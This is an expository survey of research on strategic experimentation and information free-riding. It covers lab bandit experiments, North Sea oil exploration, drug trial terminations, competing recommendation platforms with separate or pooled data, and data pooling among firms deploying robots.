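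Subjects with a common arm also did not play the best equilibrium. Hörner, Klein and Rady have shown that players who can respond to one another's past actions can all use the risky arm full-time until their belief falls to the cut-off at which a lone player would stop. Self-interested players can do no better in this game, and the rule is as simple as the lone player's. Subjects with separate arms mostly followed a cut-off rule of this kind, but those with a common arm switched back and forth two or three times a game and often left one member experimenting alone. Their behaviour looks more like the turn-taking in Keller and colleagues' equilibria.

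They had little reason to do otherwise, because in pairs the best equilibrium is worth about 1,699 points to each player and the turn-taking equilibria about 1,690. At the experiment's exchange rate the difference is roughly ten Australian cents, so the result is weak evidence of what people would do if more were at stake.

The subjects also kept using the risky arm after they should have stopped. In the longest game, some became more pessimistic than the cut-off for a lone player, beyond which nobody should use the risky arm. Among them, those with separate arms still used it between 66 and 76 per cent of the time. But a player with a separate arm can only become that pessimistic by using the risky arm for a long time, so these subjects were unusually persistent.

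Sharing information still raised earnings. In pairs, subjects with a common arm earned 1,236 points on average, compared with 1,031 for those with separate arms. In threes, the averages were 1,420 and 981. The difference for pairs is only marginally significant, because payoffs depended heavily on luck. Eye tracking confirmed that subjects used the free information. In pairs with a common arm, 39 per cent of their glances at the payoff displays went to the partner's results, compared with 14 per cent when the arms were separate.

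### Waiting for the right partner

*Be My Guinea Pig* (Boyce, Bruner and McKee, 2009) used a different design, which kept the player the same and changed the partner. In the experiment, 52 students played 20 rounds of a two-period game. In each period a player either took a safe sum or drew three balls from an urn, earning $5 for every red one. Both players saw all the draws. The safe sum was $4, $8 or $12, and each player knew the partner's safe sum.

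The best choice for a player with $8 depends on the partner. A partner with $4 should draw in any case, so the $8 player should wait and watch. A partner with $12 should never draw in the first period, so the $8 player should draw then.

If every proportion of red balls is equally likely, three draws earn $7.50 on average, so a player who could take $8 instead gives up 50 cents by drawing in the first period. The three results are worth $1.25 to him in the second period if he has no others, but only 14 cents if his partner has already supplied three.

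The $8 players drew in 22 per cent of rounds when the partner had $4 and in 47 per cent when the partner had $12. The theory predicts 0 and 100 per cent. Caution cannot explain the difference, because the safe sum was the same and the computer assigned partners at random. The players with $4 and $12 followed the prediction at least 95 per cent of the time, but a mistake cost them much more than it cost the $8 players. A $4 player who failed to draw gave up $3.75 on average, while an $8 player who should have drawn but didn't gave up 75 cents.

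More than half of the $8 players with a $12 partner did not draw, which is harder to explain. Boyce and colleagues first concluded that players undervalue information. But they had not told the players how likely each mixture of balls was, so a player who expected few red balls would also have refused to draw. The published version, *Strategic Experimentation in the Lab* (Boyce, Bruner and McKee, 2016), attributes the shortfall to mistakes and somewhat pessimistic initial beliefs, not to a dislike of risk.

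Hoelzemann and Klein avoided this ambiguity by telling their subjects the odds. The drawback is that a company at an unexplored site never knows the odds.

### Encouragement in pairs

Neither experiment could detect the encouragement effect. Conclusive successes rule it out in the exponential bandit, and a two-period game ends before anyone could benefit from it. von Essen, Huysentruyt and Miettinen (2020), in *Exploration in Teams and the Encouragement Effect*, designed a simpler game in which the effect should appear.

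Two players face four closed chests, one of which contains a treasure. The first player may open one chest at a cost of 300 points. The second player sees the result and may then open one for 200. If either finds the treasure, both receive its full value.

Suppose the treasure is worth 700. Opening one of the four chests at random is worth 175 to the second player, which is less than her cost. But if the first player has opened an empty chest, the treasure is in one of the other three, so opening one is worth 233 to her and she will try. Including that second chance, the first player can expect 350 from opening a chest, which is more than the first player's cost of 300. If the treasure is worth 1,000, the second player will open a chest even if the first player doesn't, and the first player does better to leave it to her.

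Other participants played a comparison game in which every chest contained a quarter of the treasure's value. A chest was worth the same on average, but opening one revealed nothing, so a second player who followed the first player's example must have had a motive other than learning, such as fairness. In all, 430 people in Denmark, Finland and Norway made 13,760 choices, with a new random partner in each round.

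Players opened chests 24 percentage points more often when the treasure was hidden in one of them. With a treasure of 700, second players opened a chest 88 per cent of the time after the first player had opened an empty one and 41 per cent of the time after the first player had held back. In the comparison game, they did so 32 and 7 per cent of the time. About half of the response to the first player's effort therefore occurs even without any information, which leaves about 23 points as the effect of the information. This effect was between 19 and 25 points for all four sizes of treasure.

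First players did not behave as the theory predicts for perfectly rational, selfish people. They opened chests more often the larger the treasure was, whereas the theory predicts a dip at 1,000, where they should rely on their partner. A model in which people make mistakes and care about their partner's payoff can account for this, but von Essen and colleagues added it after the original predictions had partly failed.

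Some of the 24 points may reflect a taste for gambling. With the smallest treasure, a chest was worth 125 and cost the second player 200, but 39 per cent of second players still opened one after the first player had held back, against 10 per cent in the comparison game. Only the top scorer in each role won a prize, which might have encouraged risk-taking, but a follow-up with 54 participants who earned money for every point gave similar results.

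In this game a failure encourages the partner because it eliminates a wrong answer, whereas in the bandit models of Bolton and Harris and of Keller and Rady only good news does. The experiment shows that people respond when a partner's trial improves their odds, but not that they keep experimenting past the point where a lone learner would stop, in the hope of bringing others back to experimenting. Hoelzemann and Klein suggest testing this with successes that are good news but not proof.

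### Drilling next to a neighbour

Offshore oil closely resembles the theory's standard example, because neighbouring tracts often have similar geology. In the Gulf of Mexico, a company that leases a tract from the US government must start exploring within five years or lose it. A company with neighbours might therefore wait for them to drill until its own lease has almost expired. Kenneth Hendricks and Robert Porter found in 1996 that the probability of exploration rises sharply when a lease is about to expire, according to Hodgson's *Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry* (2024).

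Free-riding would produce this pattern, but a company with no neighbours might also wait until the last year, either to postpone the expense or in case the price of oil goes up.

Neighbours may also be drilling into the same reservoir. Lin's *Do Firms Interact Strategically?* (2019) models drilling on Gulf leases with two opposing effects. A neighbour's well provides information, which is a reason to wait, but it may also drain oil the company could have extracted, which is a reason to hurry. If the two effects offset each other, companies may seem to ignore their neighbours even when they are paying close attention to them.

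Companies' private information complicates the prediction further. Hendricks and Kovenock (1989), in *Asymmetric Information, Information Externalities, and Efficiency*, expect companies to drill too little in areas they think are poor and too much in areas they think are rich.

The British North Sea is a cleaner case because when a reservoir crosses a boundary, the licence holders must share the profit, so nobody gains by racing a neighbour to the oil. Hodgson studies the exploration wells that companies drilled in its northern part between 1964 and 1990. About one in five found oil. The government licensed the area in blocks of roughly 22 by 18 kilometres, and a well gives information about blocks up to two away. A company could keep a well's results confidential for five years, and publication took about six in practice.

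Companies learned from one another's wells. A successful well nearby made a company more likely to drill and a failed one made it less likely, but another company's well had only 20 to 50 per cent as much effect as one of its own. The response was stronger once the results were public. Companies also explored less after the government had licensed more of the surrounding blocks to others, as one would expect if they were waiting for those neighbours to drill.

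### How long to keep well data confidential

To measure the losses from waiting, Hodgson estimates a model in which each company decides every month whether to drill now or learn from others first. The estimates imply that a company had a 64 per cent chance of learning the result of a rival's well while that result was still officially confidential. Companies may have learned these results by trading data, through shared employees, or by watching rivals' wells from a distance, since a successful well can look different from a failed one.

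Hodgson then simulates the industry under other conditions, measuring surplus as oil revenue minus the costs of exploration and production, in billions of 2015 dollars.

| Simulation | Exploration wells | Blocks developed | Surplus | Surplus discounted to 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual rules | 1,554 | 34 | 42.4 | 5.4 |
| Nobody waits for others' results | 1,675 | 56 | 64.5 | 9.3 |
| All results shared, drilling plans unchanged | 1,574 | 39 | 52.3 | 7.0 |
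| All results shared, companies adjust their plans | 1,557 | 37 | 39.8 | 4.7 |
| Companies maximise their joint profit | 2,202 | 89 | 81.6 | 13.0 |

In the second row, each company believes that its rivals will never drill again and that it will see no more of their past results. Exploration then happens about a year and a half earlier, and surplus rises by 52 per cent. This gain measures the loss from free-riding, but no policy could achieve it, because the companies would have to be wrong about their rivals year after year. The figure may also be too high, because the simulations stop in 1990 and a block that a company would have developed in 1992 counts as never developed.

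The next two rows separate the benefit of sharing from companies' response to it. If everyone sees every result but drills as before, companies waste fewer wells on blocks that others know to be poor, and surplus rises by about 23 per cent. Once companies realise that they will see everything, they wait more, and surplus falls to slightly below its level under the actual rules, although the difference is within the simulations' margin of error.

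A government can influence how long companies wait to explore by changing how long they may keep their data confidential. Hodgson simulates confidentiality periods of 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10 years. Shortening the period from five years to zero reduces the number of exploration wells by about 2.5 per cent, because companies have more to gain by waiting. It also raises the number of blocks developed per exploration well by 11.6 per cent, because companies choose better places to drill. Discounted surplus rises by 28 per cent, to $6.85 billion, the highest of the five periods.

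Lengthening the period from five years to 7.5 also improves the outcome, because companies wait less. Beyond 7.5 years, the loss from slower learning exceeds the gain from extra drilling. The actual five-year rule, which the government had negotiated with the large oil companies, did worse than either alternative.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the table. Every company sees every result both when companies must publish immediately and in the fourth row. Yet discounted surplus is $6.85 billion in one simulation and $4.7 billion in the other, compared with $5.4 billion under the actual rules. The model gives good reason to think that immediate publication makes companies wait more and drill in better places, but it is less clear which effect is larger.

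Hodgson also tests a policy that avoids this choice. If the government gave each company the same number of blocks but grouped each company's blocks together, each would learn more from its own wells and have less to gain from watching others. Companies would develop 14 per cent more blocks, and discounted surplus would rise by 4 per cent.

The estimates depend on Hodgson's assumption that in 1964 companies already knew the average success rate and how similar neighbouring blocks tend to be. Hodgson estimates both from wells drilled up to 1990. If the companies were more pessimistic than this, some of what the model counts as free-riding may have been caution.

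The oil companies may also have been waiting for a higher oil price. Hodgson reports that price swings cost the industry much less than free-riding did. But the results table gives identical figures for the simulation without price uncertainty and the one with grouped licences. The figures for grouped licences match the text, so those for the simulation without price uncertainty are probably a mistake.

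Research on fracking, where companies are unsure how best to drill rather than where the oil is, has had mixed results. Hodgson cites Andrew Steck's finding of substantial free-riding in fracking, but also Thomas Covert's finding that companies did not deliberately experiment when they were unsure which technique was best. If a company would not experiment even on its own, seeing other companies' results cannot make it experiment less.

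### Competitors' failed drugs

When a drug company abandons a project, its competitors learn that the approach may not work, which is a reason to give up too, and that they have one fewer rival, which is a reason to continue. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, measures which effect is stronger using a difference-in-differences design. It compares the change in how often companies drop projects after a relevant competitor fails with the change over the same period for projects that the news does not affect.

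When a competitor's drug project fails, what companies learn from the failure affects their decisions more than the reduced competition does. They respond most to a failure in the same market and with the same technology, which more than doubles their tendency to end their own project. Learners in the exponential bandit also become more likely to stop when they see someone else's trial fail.

Krieger shows that companies use their rivals' results once they have them, but does not show the other half of free-riding, which is delaying their own trials to get those results. It is also hard to tell whether the companies were right to stop their trials, because if nobody finishes testing a drug, nobody learns whether it would have worked.

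How much others learn from a trial also depends on the drug. Frankel, Krieger and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment*, link each drug candidate to later drugs with similar molecules. They find that novel candidates are more likely than incremental ones to inspire successful drugs. The gap between a trial's value to the company that pays for it and its value to everyone should therefore be wider for novel drugs, and free-riding should discourage their development more. But Frankel and colleagues point out that incremental candidates are easier to evaluate, so a company might neglect novel drugs even if it could keep every result to itself.

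## Platforms that learn from one pool of user data

Oil and drug companies pay for their own trials and decide when to stop. On a search engine or a music service, the platform decides what to try, and its users suffer when a recommendation is bad. Users can influence this only by choosing a platform. Jagadeesan and colleagues study which algorithms two competing platforms will offer under these conditions, and whether users do better when the platforms keep their data separate or pool it. They find that pooling rules out both the worst and the best outcomes for users.

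### How the platforms compete

Each platform commits to a bandit algorithm, a rule that picks an arm for every information state. Then N users simultaneously choose a platform and stay on it. In every round, the platform picks an arm for each of its users, and both the user and the platform see the reward. Each arm is equally good for all users. The two platforms share one information state if their data is pooled; otherwise, each has its own.

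Users want the highest total reward over time. Each platform wants to maximize its number of users, which stands in for income from advertising or subscriptions. Users' choices of platform can have more than one equilibrium, so a platform judges an algorithm by the smallest number of users it would have in any of them.

Jagadeesan and colleagues measure how well the market serves users by the user quality level, which is the payoff of the worst-off user in the worst equilibrium among the users for a given pair of algorithms. They compare it with two benchmarks based on R(n), a user's payoff from an algorithm when n users are all on the platform that runs it. The lone optimum is the highest R(1) that any algorithm can achieve, and the team optimum is the highest R(N).

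When there is only one user, that user always gets the best policy in equilibrium, because if neither platform offered it, either could win the user by switching to it. This parallels the standard result that two sellers of the same product are enough to drive its price down to cost.

The oil example can show what changes with a second user if the two companies are the users and two advisers are the platforms. An adviser tells its clients when to drill at the new site and when to return to the old one, and the clients bear the costs. The numbers are the same as in the first oil example, with a starting belief of 1/2. This illustration does not come from Jagadeesan and colleagues, whose theorems on pooled data are about a risky arm with noisy payoffs. In the oil example, a single strike settles whether the new site is good.

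### When each platform keeps its own data

With separate data, all the users end up on one platform. To see why, suppose that platform 1 has N₁ users, platform 2 has N₂, and nobody wants to move. A user who moved to platform 2 would be its (N₂ + 1)th user, so R₂(N₂ + 1) can't be higher than R₁(N₁). By the same reasoning, R₁(N₁ + 1) can't be higher than R₂(N₂). But if users benefit from the data that other users bring, R₁(N₁ + 1) is higher than R₁(N₁). Putting these together gives

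R₂(N₂ + 1) ≤ R₁(N₁) < R₁(N₁ + 1) ≤ R₂(N₂),

which means that platform 2 would serve its users worse if it had one more of them. That contradicts the assumption that data help.

The assumption does not hold for every algorithm. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove it for essentially all algorithms when users do not discount the future, and for Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm, when there are two users who discount it. In the oil example, it holds for every rule that drills at first and stops at a fixed cut-off.

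Once all N users are on platform 1, a user who leaves loses the benefit of the others' data. She will stay as long as R₁(N), her reward on platform 1, is at least R₂(1), her reward as the only user of platform 2. R₂(1) can't exceed the best reward achievable from one user's data, so platform 1 can keep all its users with any algorithm that gives them at least that much, even if platform 2's algorithm is better for every possible number of users.

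The table shows some rules an adviser could use to keep both clients.

| Belief at which the adviser stops drilling | Years until two clients stop, without a strike | Payoff to each of two clients | Payoff to a single client |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.412 | 1.8 | 1.125 | 1.105 |
| 0.333 | 3.5 | 1.177 | 1.125 |
| 0.250 (team optimum) | 5.5 | 1.192 | 1.111 |
| 0.068 | 13.1 | 1.125 | 1.034 |

An adviser who uses the first rule gives up on drilling after less than two years, whereas a team would continue for five and a half. A rival adviser who uses the lone cut-off of 1/3 is better for clients, whether it has one or two. But a client that switches to the rival alone gets 1.125, no more than it already has. An adviser can also err in the other direction and keep its clients drilling for 13 years.

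Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that every quality level from the lone optimum to the team optimum occurs in some equilibrium, and that no equilibrium lies outside this range. In the example, the companies may get anything from 1.125 to 1.192.

The companies could not reach the top of the range when they shared results and made their own decisions. They can reach it here because a client that leaves an adviser who follows the team optimum stops seeing the other company's wells, so it can no longer free-ride. Separate data protect bad algorithms from competition, but also good ones that ask users to do their share of experimenting.

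Factors outside the model determine where in the range a market ends up. A platform that cares about its reputation may offer more than it has to, and one that earns money by recommending certain products may offer less. A platform that enters first and gathers all the users can settle at the bottom of the range, because a newcomer can win them only by offering a single user more than that user already gets. If the first platform has also collected data before the newcomer arrives, it can keep its users with an even worse algorithm.

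The range is wide when there are many patient users. Suppose a good algorithm's regret, the reward it loses by not always using the best arm, grows with the square root of the number of trials. One user alone then loses about √T over T rounds. N users on one platform make NT trials and lose about √(NT) in total, or √(T/N) each. (Jagadeesan and colleagues' informal comparison uses the total.) Over 10,000 rounds, a user would lose about 100 alone but only 10 as one of 100 users. If users care only about the next recommendation, the range shrinks to a single point, because the platform has to make that recommendation before it learns anything from them.

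### When the platforms share a pool

Pooling data prevents a platform from making up for a worse algorithm with more data. But it also removes users' reason to stay on a platform that follows the team optimum. A user who leaves loses nothing, because her new platform also learns from the other users' results.

Suppose both advisers follow the team optimum and tell their clients to stop drilling at a belief of 0.25, so each company gets 1.192. Now one adviser instead tells its clients to drill until the belief falls to 0.42 and then watch. A company that moves to this adviser gets 1.239, the same as the company that broke its agreement in the section on free-riding, and the company that stays gets 1.131. The second company doesn't move too, because both would then stop at 0.42 and it would get only about 1.12. The adviser that changed its rule can now count on one client, whereas before both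 companies might have chosen its rival.

Jagadeesan and colleagues generalize this. If both platforms run algorithm A on pooled data, each user gets the same payoff on either platform. Any division of users between the platforms is then an equilibrium, including one that leaves a platform with no users, so neither platform is guaranteed any.

A platform running A gains by switching to another algorithm, B, only if the switch breaks up the equilibrium in which all N users use A. To do that, it must attract a single user while the other N − 1 still use A. That user faces the same choice as in a game where users pick their own algorithms and share all results, when everybody else has chosen A. Two platforms running A are therefore in equilibrium if and only if A is a symmetric equilibrium of that game.

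Competition forces each platform to give each user what is best for her, taking the other users' experiments as given. She does best when those users do most of the experimenting, so competition leads to the same free-riding as in earlier sections, even though users never decide when to experiment.

Bolton and Harris had already solved the users' game for a risky arm with noisy payoffs. The undiscounted version with some free outside information has exactly one symmetric equilibrium, and Jagadeesan and colleagues show that its payoff lies strictly between the lone optimum and the team optimum. As with the oil companies, a user can always follow the lone policy and also learn from the others, but free-riding keeps everyone short of the team optimum. With discounting, Jagadeesan and colleagues prove only that the payoff is at least as high as the lone optimum and below the team optimum.

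If the same step applies to the oil example, the advisers offer part-time drilling, as in Keller and colleagues' symmetric equilibrium, and each company gets a payoff of 1.147. The next table extends the comparison to more users, using payoffs from the earlier tables.

| Users | Separate data: possible payoffs | Pooled data: payoff in the symmetric equilibrium | How far up the range |
|---|---|---|---|
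| 2 | 1.125 to 1.192 | 1.147 | 33% |
| 4 | 1.125 to 1.267 | 1.152 | 19% |
| 10 | 1.125 to 1.358 | 1.153 | 12% |

Whether pooling helps depends on what the platforms would have done otherwise. With two companies, it helps if their adviser would have stopped drilling at a belief above 0.39 or below 0.10, and does harm if the adviser would have stopped between those beliefs. An adviser who used the single-company cut-off of 1/3 for both clients, without looking for the best rule for a team, would already give them 1.177.

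Pooling looks worse as the number of users grows, because the team optimum rises much faster than the equilibrium payoff. The exponential bandit may exaggerate this, since it has no encouragement effect. The theorems on pooled data also cover only platforms that run the same algorithm. When the companies took turns, their average payoff was 1.167, so platforms with different algorithms might do better than 1.147.

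Jagadeesan and colleagues conclude that keeping data separate and steering the market towards its best equilibrium is a better policy than data sharing. They do not say how a regulator could steer the market. If nobody can, a regulator who expects a dominant platform to offer as little as possible has good reason to prefer data sharing.

### Loosening the assumptions

Real users can change platforms at any time. Jagadeesan and colleagues argue informally that this makes no difference when data is pooled, because a user who switches back and forth is in effect using a mixture of the two algorithms, and a platform could offer that mixture itself. They leave the question open for separate data, because it is unclear what a user knows when she moves. The answer could matter a lot, because in the oil example a client that has seen its partner's dry wells could take that knowledge to the rival,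 which would make it harder for the adviser to keep the client.

The separate-data results also assume that users all gather on one platform. If two identical advisers both stop at 0.412 and each company picks one by tossing a coin, the companies choose the same adviser half the time. Their average payoff is then 1.115, below the lone optimum. Jagadeesan and colleagues note that allowing such random choices can push the quality level well below the bottom of their range. With pooled data, it doesn't matter which platform each user chooses, an advantage that the main comparison leaves out.

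The equilibria also depend on each platform assuming that users will settle in the way that is worst for it. If each platform assumed the best case instead, any two platforms with the same algorithm would be in equilibrium, however bad the algorithm.

Many people use several platforms at once. *How Does Competition Affect Exploration vs. Exploitation?* models firms that recommend content to such users, and compares a forward-looking algorithm with one that optimizes only the next recommendation. In the model, competing firms explore less than a monopoly does. If users are impatient, competition also lowers the return on developing the forward-looking algorithm. That algorithm always benefits users when firms compete, but it can harm them under a monopoly.

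*Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (2026) studies platforms whose users choose between them partly by taste and partly by how accurate each platform's predictions are. Each platform trains on the users it has, becomes better at serving them, and learns little about anybody else, so the platforms become too specialised. The paper proposes that a platform query its rivals' models and train on the answers, and in the experiments a small number of queries closed most of the gap. This kind of sharing needs no agreement. Jagadeesan and colleagues similarly observe that search engines can query one another and so build up something close to a shared information state.

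### Users who care only about today

The users in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model come back every round, so they benefit later from experiments that lower their rewards now. In *Competing Bandits* (Aridor, Mansour and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2025), users arrive one at a time and use a platform once, each picking the firm that offers her the better expected reward. The firms face the same bandit problem, commit to an algorithm in advance, and see only their own users' results.

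In this setting, exploration can leave a firm with no users. Imagine a familiar recommendation that satisfies half of all users and a new one that is equally likely to satisfy 90 per cent or nobody. Firm A uses a greedy algorithm, which always recommends whatever looks best on current evidence. Firm B plans to try the new recommendation on its first user and then act on the result. If the first user chose B, the second would have a 0.68 chance of being satisfied there, against 0.5 at A. But the first user would have only a 0.45 chance at B, so she goes to A. The second user knows this, so she knows that B still has no data and would try the new recommendation on her. She also goes to A, as does everyone after her.

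Aridor and colleagues prove this in general for users who know both algorithms and choose at random between equally good firms. If one firm's algorithm is greedy, the other firm loses every user starting in the first round when its own algorithm would not be greedy. Being greedy is therefore a firm's best choice whatever its rival does, and in the example nobody ever finds out whether the new recommendation is better.

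This is consistent with the results of Jagadeesan and colleagues. In both models, competition leads platforms to give users what they want, and users who will never return do not want platforms to experiment.

Competing firms can still have reason to explore if a fixed share of users pick a firm at random. An exploring firm then always has users to learn from, and a sufficiently better algorithm eventually wins all the users who compare firms. But any algorithm that explores can lose to a copy of itself that sometimes makes the greedy choice instead, even though the copy learns more slowly.

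Pooling would not help firm B, because its first user would still prefer firm A. When some users choose at random, pooling might even weaken firm B's incentive to explore. Firm B benefits from exploring by learning more than its rival, and with a pool the rival would learn just as much.

*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) studies a company that tests two recommendation algorithms on different groups of users while both learn from all the data. A greedy algorithm run by itself can settle permanently on a poor arm, so its regret grows in proportion to time. If it shares data with an algorithm that explores, its regret stays below a constant, like that of Jung and colleagues' free rider. The exploring algorithm takes on all the regret from exploring, so the greedy one looks better in the test. If the company then gives the greedy algorithm to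 everybody, its regret can again grow in proportion to time. The test ranks the two algorithms correctly when the worse one is worse because it explores too much.

Users who compare platforms by the quality of their recommendations would make the same mistake as this company, because they would reward the platform that free-rides on the other's experiments.

Li and colleagues describe a field experiment by Brennan and colleagues in which one algorithm influenced another through shared data. A large platform showed some users more recent content. Other users, whose algorithm had not changed, also began to watch more recent content, because that algorithm was learning from the first group's behaviour. Li and colleagues suggest that companies that can't separate their data give the apparent winner of a test a larger share of users, and distrust the test if overall results get worse.

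### What a head start is worth

A platform that enters a market early gains both data and a reputation. To separate their effects, Aridor and colleagues simulate two firms that compete for 2,000 users, who arrive one at a time. Each user goes to the firm with the higher reputation score, which is the average reward of that firm's last 100 users. The firms choose among ten arms, each of which either satisfies a user or doesn't.

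Each firm runs one of three algorithms. The first is greedy. The second is greedy 95 per cent of the time and otherwise picks an arm at random. The third, Thompson sampling, draws a possible success rate for each arm from the current probability distribution for that rate and uses the arm with the highest draw, so it tries uncertain arms often at first and rarely tries poor ones later. Without competition, Thompson sampling does best in the long run and the greedy algorithm does worst.

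Aridor and colleagues run each contest on 1,000 randomly drawn sets of arms for each of three kinds of problem. In "heavy-tail" problems, many arms are very good or very bad. When both firms start together with the results of 20 earlier users each, Thompson sampling wins only 31 per cent of users against the greedy algorithm. In at least half of these contests, one firm wins every user. A firm that falls behind early gets no new users, so it cannot learn or improve its score. With 250 earlier users each, Thompson sampling gets past the early phase in which exploring lowers its score before the competition starts, and it wins 72 per cent of users.

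Exploration does not always have this disadvantage, because sometimes no arm is bad enough for trying it to do much harm. If one arm satisfies 70 per cent of users and the other nine each satisfy 50 per cent, Thompson sampling wins 68 per cent of users against the greedy algorithm, even when each algorithm has had 20 earlier users.

Aridor and colleagues then let one firm, the incumbent, serve 200 users before the other firm enters. To isolate the data advantage, they leave those 200 users out of the incumbent's reputation score. To isolate the reputation advantage, they keep the score but erase the data from the incumbent's algorithm. The table gives the incumbent's share of users on heavy-tail problems after the entrant arrives.

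| Incumbent's algorithm | Entrant's algorithm | No head start | Data advantage only | Reputation advantage only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | Thompson sampling | 50% | 99% | 98% | 99.7% |
| Thompson sampling | Greedy | 31% | 85% | 66% | 88% |
| Greedy | Thompson sampling | 69% | 82% | 79% | 83% |
| Greedy | Greedy | 50% | 67% | 67% | 70% |

Each advantage is large on its own. When the incumbent uses Thompson sampling, the data advantage is larger, because the algorithm collects better data in the same 200 rounds but has a lower score at first. When the incumbent uses a greedy algorithm, the two are similar. In the other two kinds of problem, a head start is worth less. If both firms use Thompson sampling, the data advantage alone gives the incumbent 75 to 80 per cent of users, and the reputation advantage alone gives it 65 to 73 per cent.

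Competition magnifies small differences. In simulations where both firms use Thompson sampling on heavy-tail problems, a head start of 50 users gives the incumbent 95 per cent of the market. *The Perils of Exploration under Competition* (Aridor, Liu and colleagues, 2019), an earlier report on the simulations, contrasts this with studies that found little benefit from small amounts of extra data. Those studies looked at firms learning on their own, where a firm doesn't lose future users because of a slightly worse start.

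A shared pool would remove the data advantage, since the entrant would begin with everything the incumbent had learned. It would not directly remove the reputation advantage. Users would still see a long record for the incumbent and almost none for the entrant, and an entrant with a lower score would get no chance to raise it. The entrant's reputation could depend on when it got the pool. If it had the data before serving its first users, it could serve them about as well as the incumbent and earn a similar score. If it got the data only after a poor start, better recommendations would not help, because it would have no users. Aridor and colleagues did not simulate a pool, so this is an inference from their model.

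The pool may also change what the incumbent does before a competitor enters. In the simulations with a head start, Thompson sampling is the incumbent's best choice, because it loses no users by exploring while it is alone in the market. Consumers are better off than when the two firms start together and both choose to be greedy.

Experiments that give the incumbent only one advantage at a time suggest that this incentive comes mostly from the data. On heavy-tail problems, the entrant does best to be greedy. Against a greedy entrant, an incumbent with only the data advantage wins 85 per cent of users if it uses Thompson sampling and 67 per cent if it is greedy. An incumbent with only the reputation advantage wins 66 per cent with Thompson sampling and 67 per cent if greedy, so exploring gains it nothing. An incumbent that expected to share its data with every newcomer would be left with roughly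 the reputation advantage alone, and would have little reason to explore.

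## Data sharing between firms that sell in the same market, and laws that require it

A platform that explores gives its users worse recommendations for a while in order to learn. Many products collect data without making their service worse. A warehouse robot records how it grips each box as it packs orders, and engineers can use those records to improve the software that controls every robot. A search engine learns from its users' clicks. Companies like these don't have to run special trials, but sharing data can change how many robots they buy or how much they invest in quality.

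### Pooling data from machines in use

In *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries*, Tong and Manea (2026) model two identical companies that buy machines over two periods. All machines are equally productive in the first period, and their productivity in the second depends on how many machines supplied data in the first. Under private learning, each company has only its own fleet's data, but if the companies pool their data, each has the data from both fleets.

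Unlike in the oil example, nobody doubts that the technology works, and a robot earns money while it collects data. Pooling data therefore cannot end learning early, but it can change how many robots each company buys.

If the price of the output is fixed, pooling always raises profits. A company in a pool could buy the same fleet as it would alone and have better software in the second period. But the companies still buy fewer robots than a planner who maximises their joint profit would, because each ignores what its data is worth to the other.

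Suppose a robot earns $10,000 in the first year. A fleet of 100 costs $1.5 million, and doubling the fleet quadruples the cost. With data from N robots, a robot's second-year earnings are 2 − e^(−N/τ) times its first-year earnings, so data can at most double them. On a slow learning curve, with τ = 400, data from 100 robots gives 22 per cent of the possible improvement. On a fast curve, with τ = 50, it gives 86 per cent. The companies buy no robots in the second year and do not discount second-year earnings.

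| | Slow curve: robots per company | Slow curve: profit per company | Fast curve: robots per company | Fast curve: profit per company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private learning | 78 | $786,000 | 104 | $1,368,000 |
| Pooled data, each company for itself | 82 | $908,000 | 101 | $1,482,000 |
| Pooled data, joint profit maximised | 88 | $912,000 | 102 | $1,482,000 |

On the slow curve, pooling data adds $122,000 to each company's profit, and choosing the fleets jointly would add only $4,000 more. Free-riding affects only a small part of the decision because the companies would buy most of the robots for their earnings alone. The two oil companies, by contrast, got about a third of the possible gain from sharing when both drilled part-time.

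### The sign test

Pooling raises the number of robots on the slow curve and lowers it on the fast one. Tong and Manea give a test that predicts which will happen. Write η(N) for a robot's productivity with data from N robots, and η′(N) for the slope of that curve. If x is the fleet that a company would buy under private learning, pooling leads it to buy more exactly when

η(2x) − η(x) + x[η′(2x) − η′(x)]

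is positive. (There is a further term if companies can expand their fleets in the second period.)

The first difference is the productivity gain from pooling, which makes an additional robot more profitable. The term in brackets is negative if the curve flattens, because an additional robot's data then improves the company's fleet less when the company already has its rival's data.

On the slow curve, pooling the data would raise what a company with 78 robots earns from one more robot in the second year by about $1,460. It would lower the value of that robot's data to the rest of the fleet by about $280. The gain exceeds the loss, so the company buys more robots. On the fast curve, the company has 104 robots, and pooling raises the earnings from one more by only $1,080. The value of that robot's data falls by more than this, from about $2,590 to $320, because the software has already learned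 nearly everything by training on the rival's data. The company therefore buys fewer robots.

For curves of this shape, the test is whether a company on its own would buy fewer than τ robots. The result depends on whether there is still much to learn after the data has doubled. Tong and Manea conclude that a uniform subsidy for early buyers may be misdirected.

A smaller fleet is not always a loss. On the fast curve, even a planner would buy fewer robots than two companies that kept their data private, because companies that pool their data don't need to collect the same data twice.

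### When better technology lowers the price

These results assume a fixed price, but if both companies' robots become more productive, the companies sell more and the price may fall. Tong and Manea study this with Cournot competition, in which companies choose quantities and the price adjusts until the market buys everything. They first let the companies choose whether to share data. The pool forms only if both agree, so it is always an equilibrium for both to refuse.

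In the simplest case, fleets are fixed, and the companies gain from pooling data only if the extra output raises the industry's total revenue. Suppose each company has 100 robots, and the price falls by $1 for every additional million orders. A robot packs 12,000 orders a year with its owner's data and 14,000 with pooled data, so pooling raises total output from 2.4 to 2.8 million orders.

| Price if hardly any orders were on offer | Price with private data | Revenue per company | Price with pooled data | Revenue per company |
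|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | $3.60 | $4.32 million | $3.20 | $4.48 million |
| $5 | $2.60 | $3.12 million | $2.20 | $3.08 million |

The companies share in the larger market but not the smaller one. In general, they share if demand is elastic over the relevant range, meaning that a one per cent fall in price raises sales by more than one per cent. Tong and Manea infer that a law requiring companies to share is least likely to help in markets for necessities, where demand is usually inelastic.

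That inference is based on the companies' revenue and ignores the effect on their customers. In the smaller market, pooling costs the two companies $80,000 together, but it is worth about $1.04 million to customers by the usual measure of consumer surplus. A legal duty to share may be most useful when companies refuse to share because prices would fall.

If the companies also choose how many robots to buy, pooling has another drawback for them, because each company's early robots make its rival more productive and so lower the later price. In Tong and Manea's simulations, pooling slightly reduces early purchases where customers are sensitive to price. It increases them in a market that can absorb little extra output, but there the companies would refuse to pool. The gain from pooling rises slightly with the number of companies when demand is elastic, and falls as that number grows when the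 market is close to saturation.

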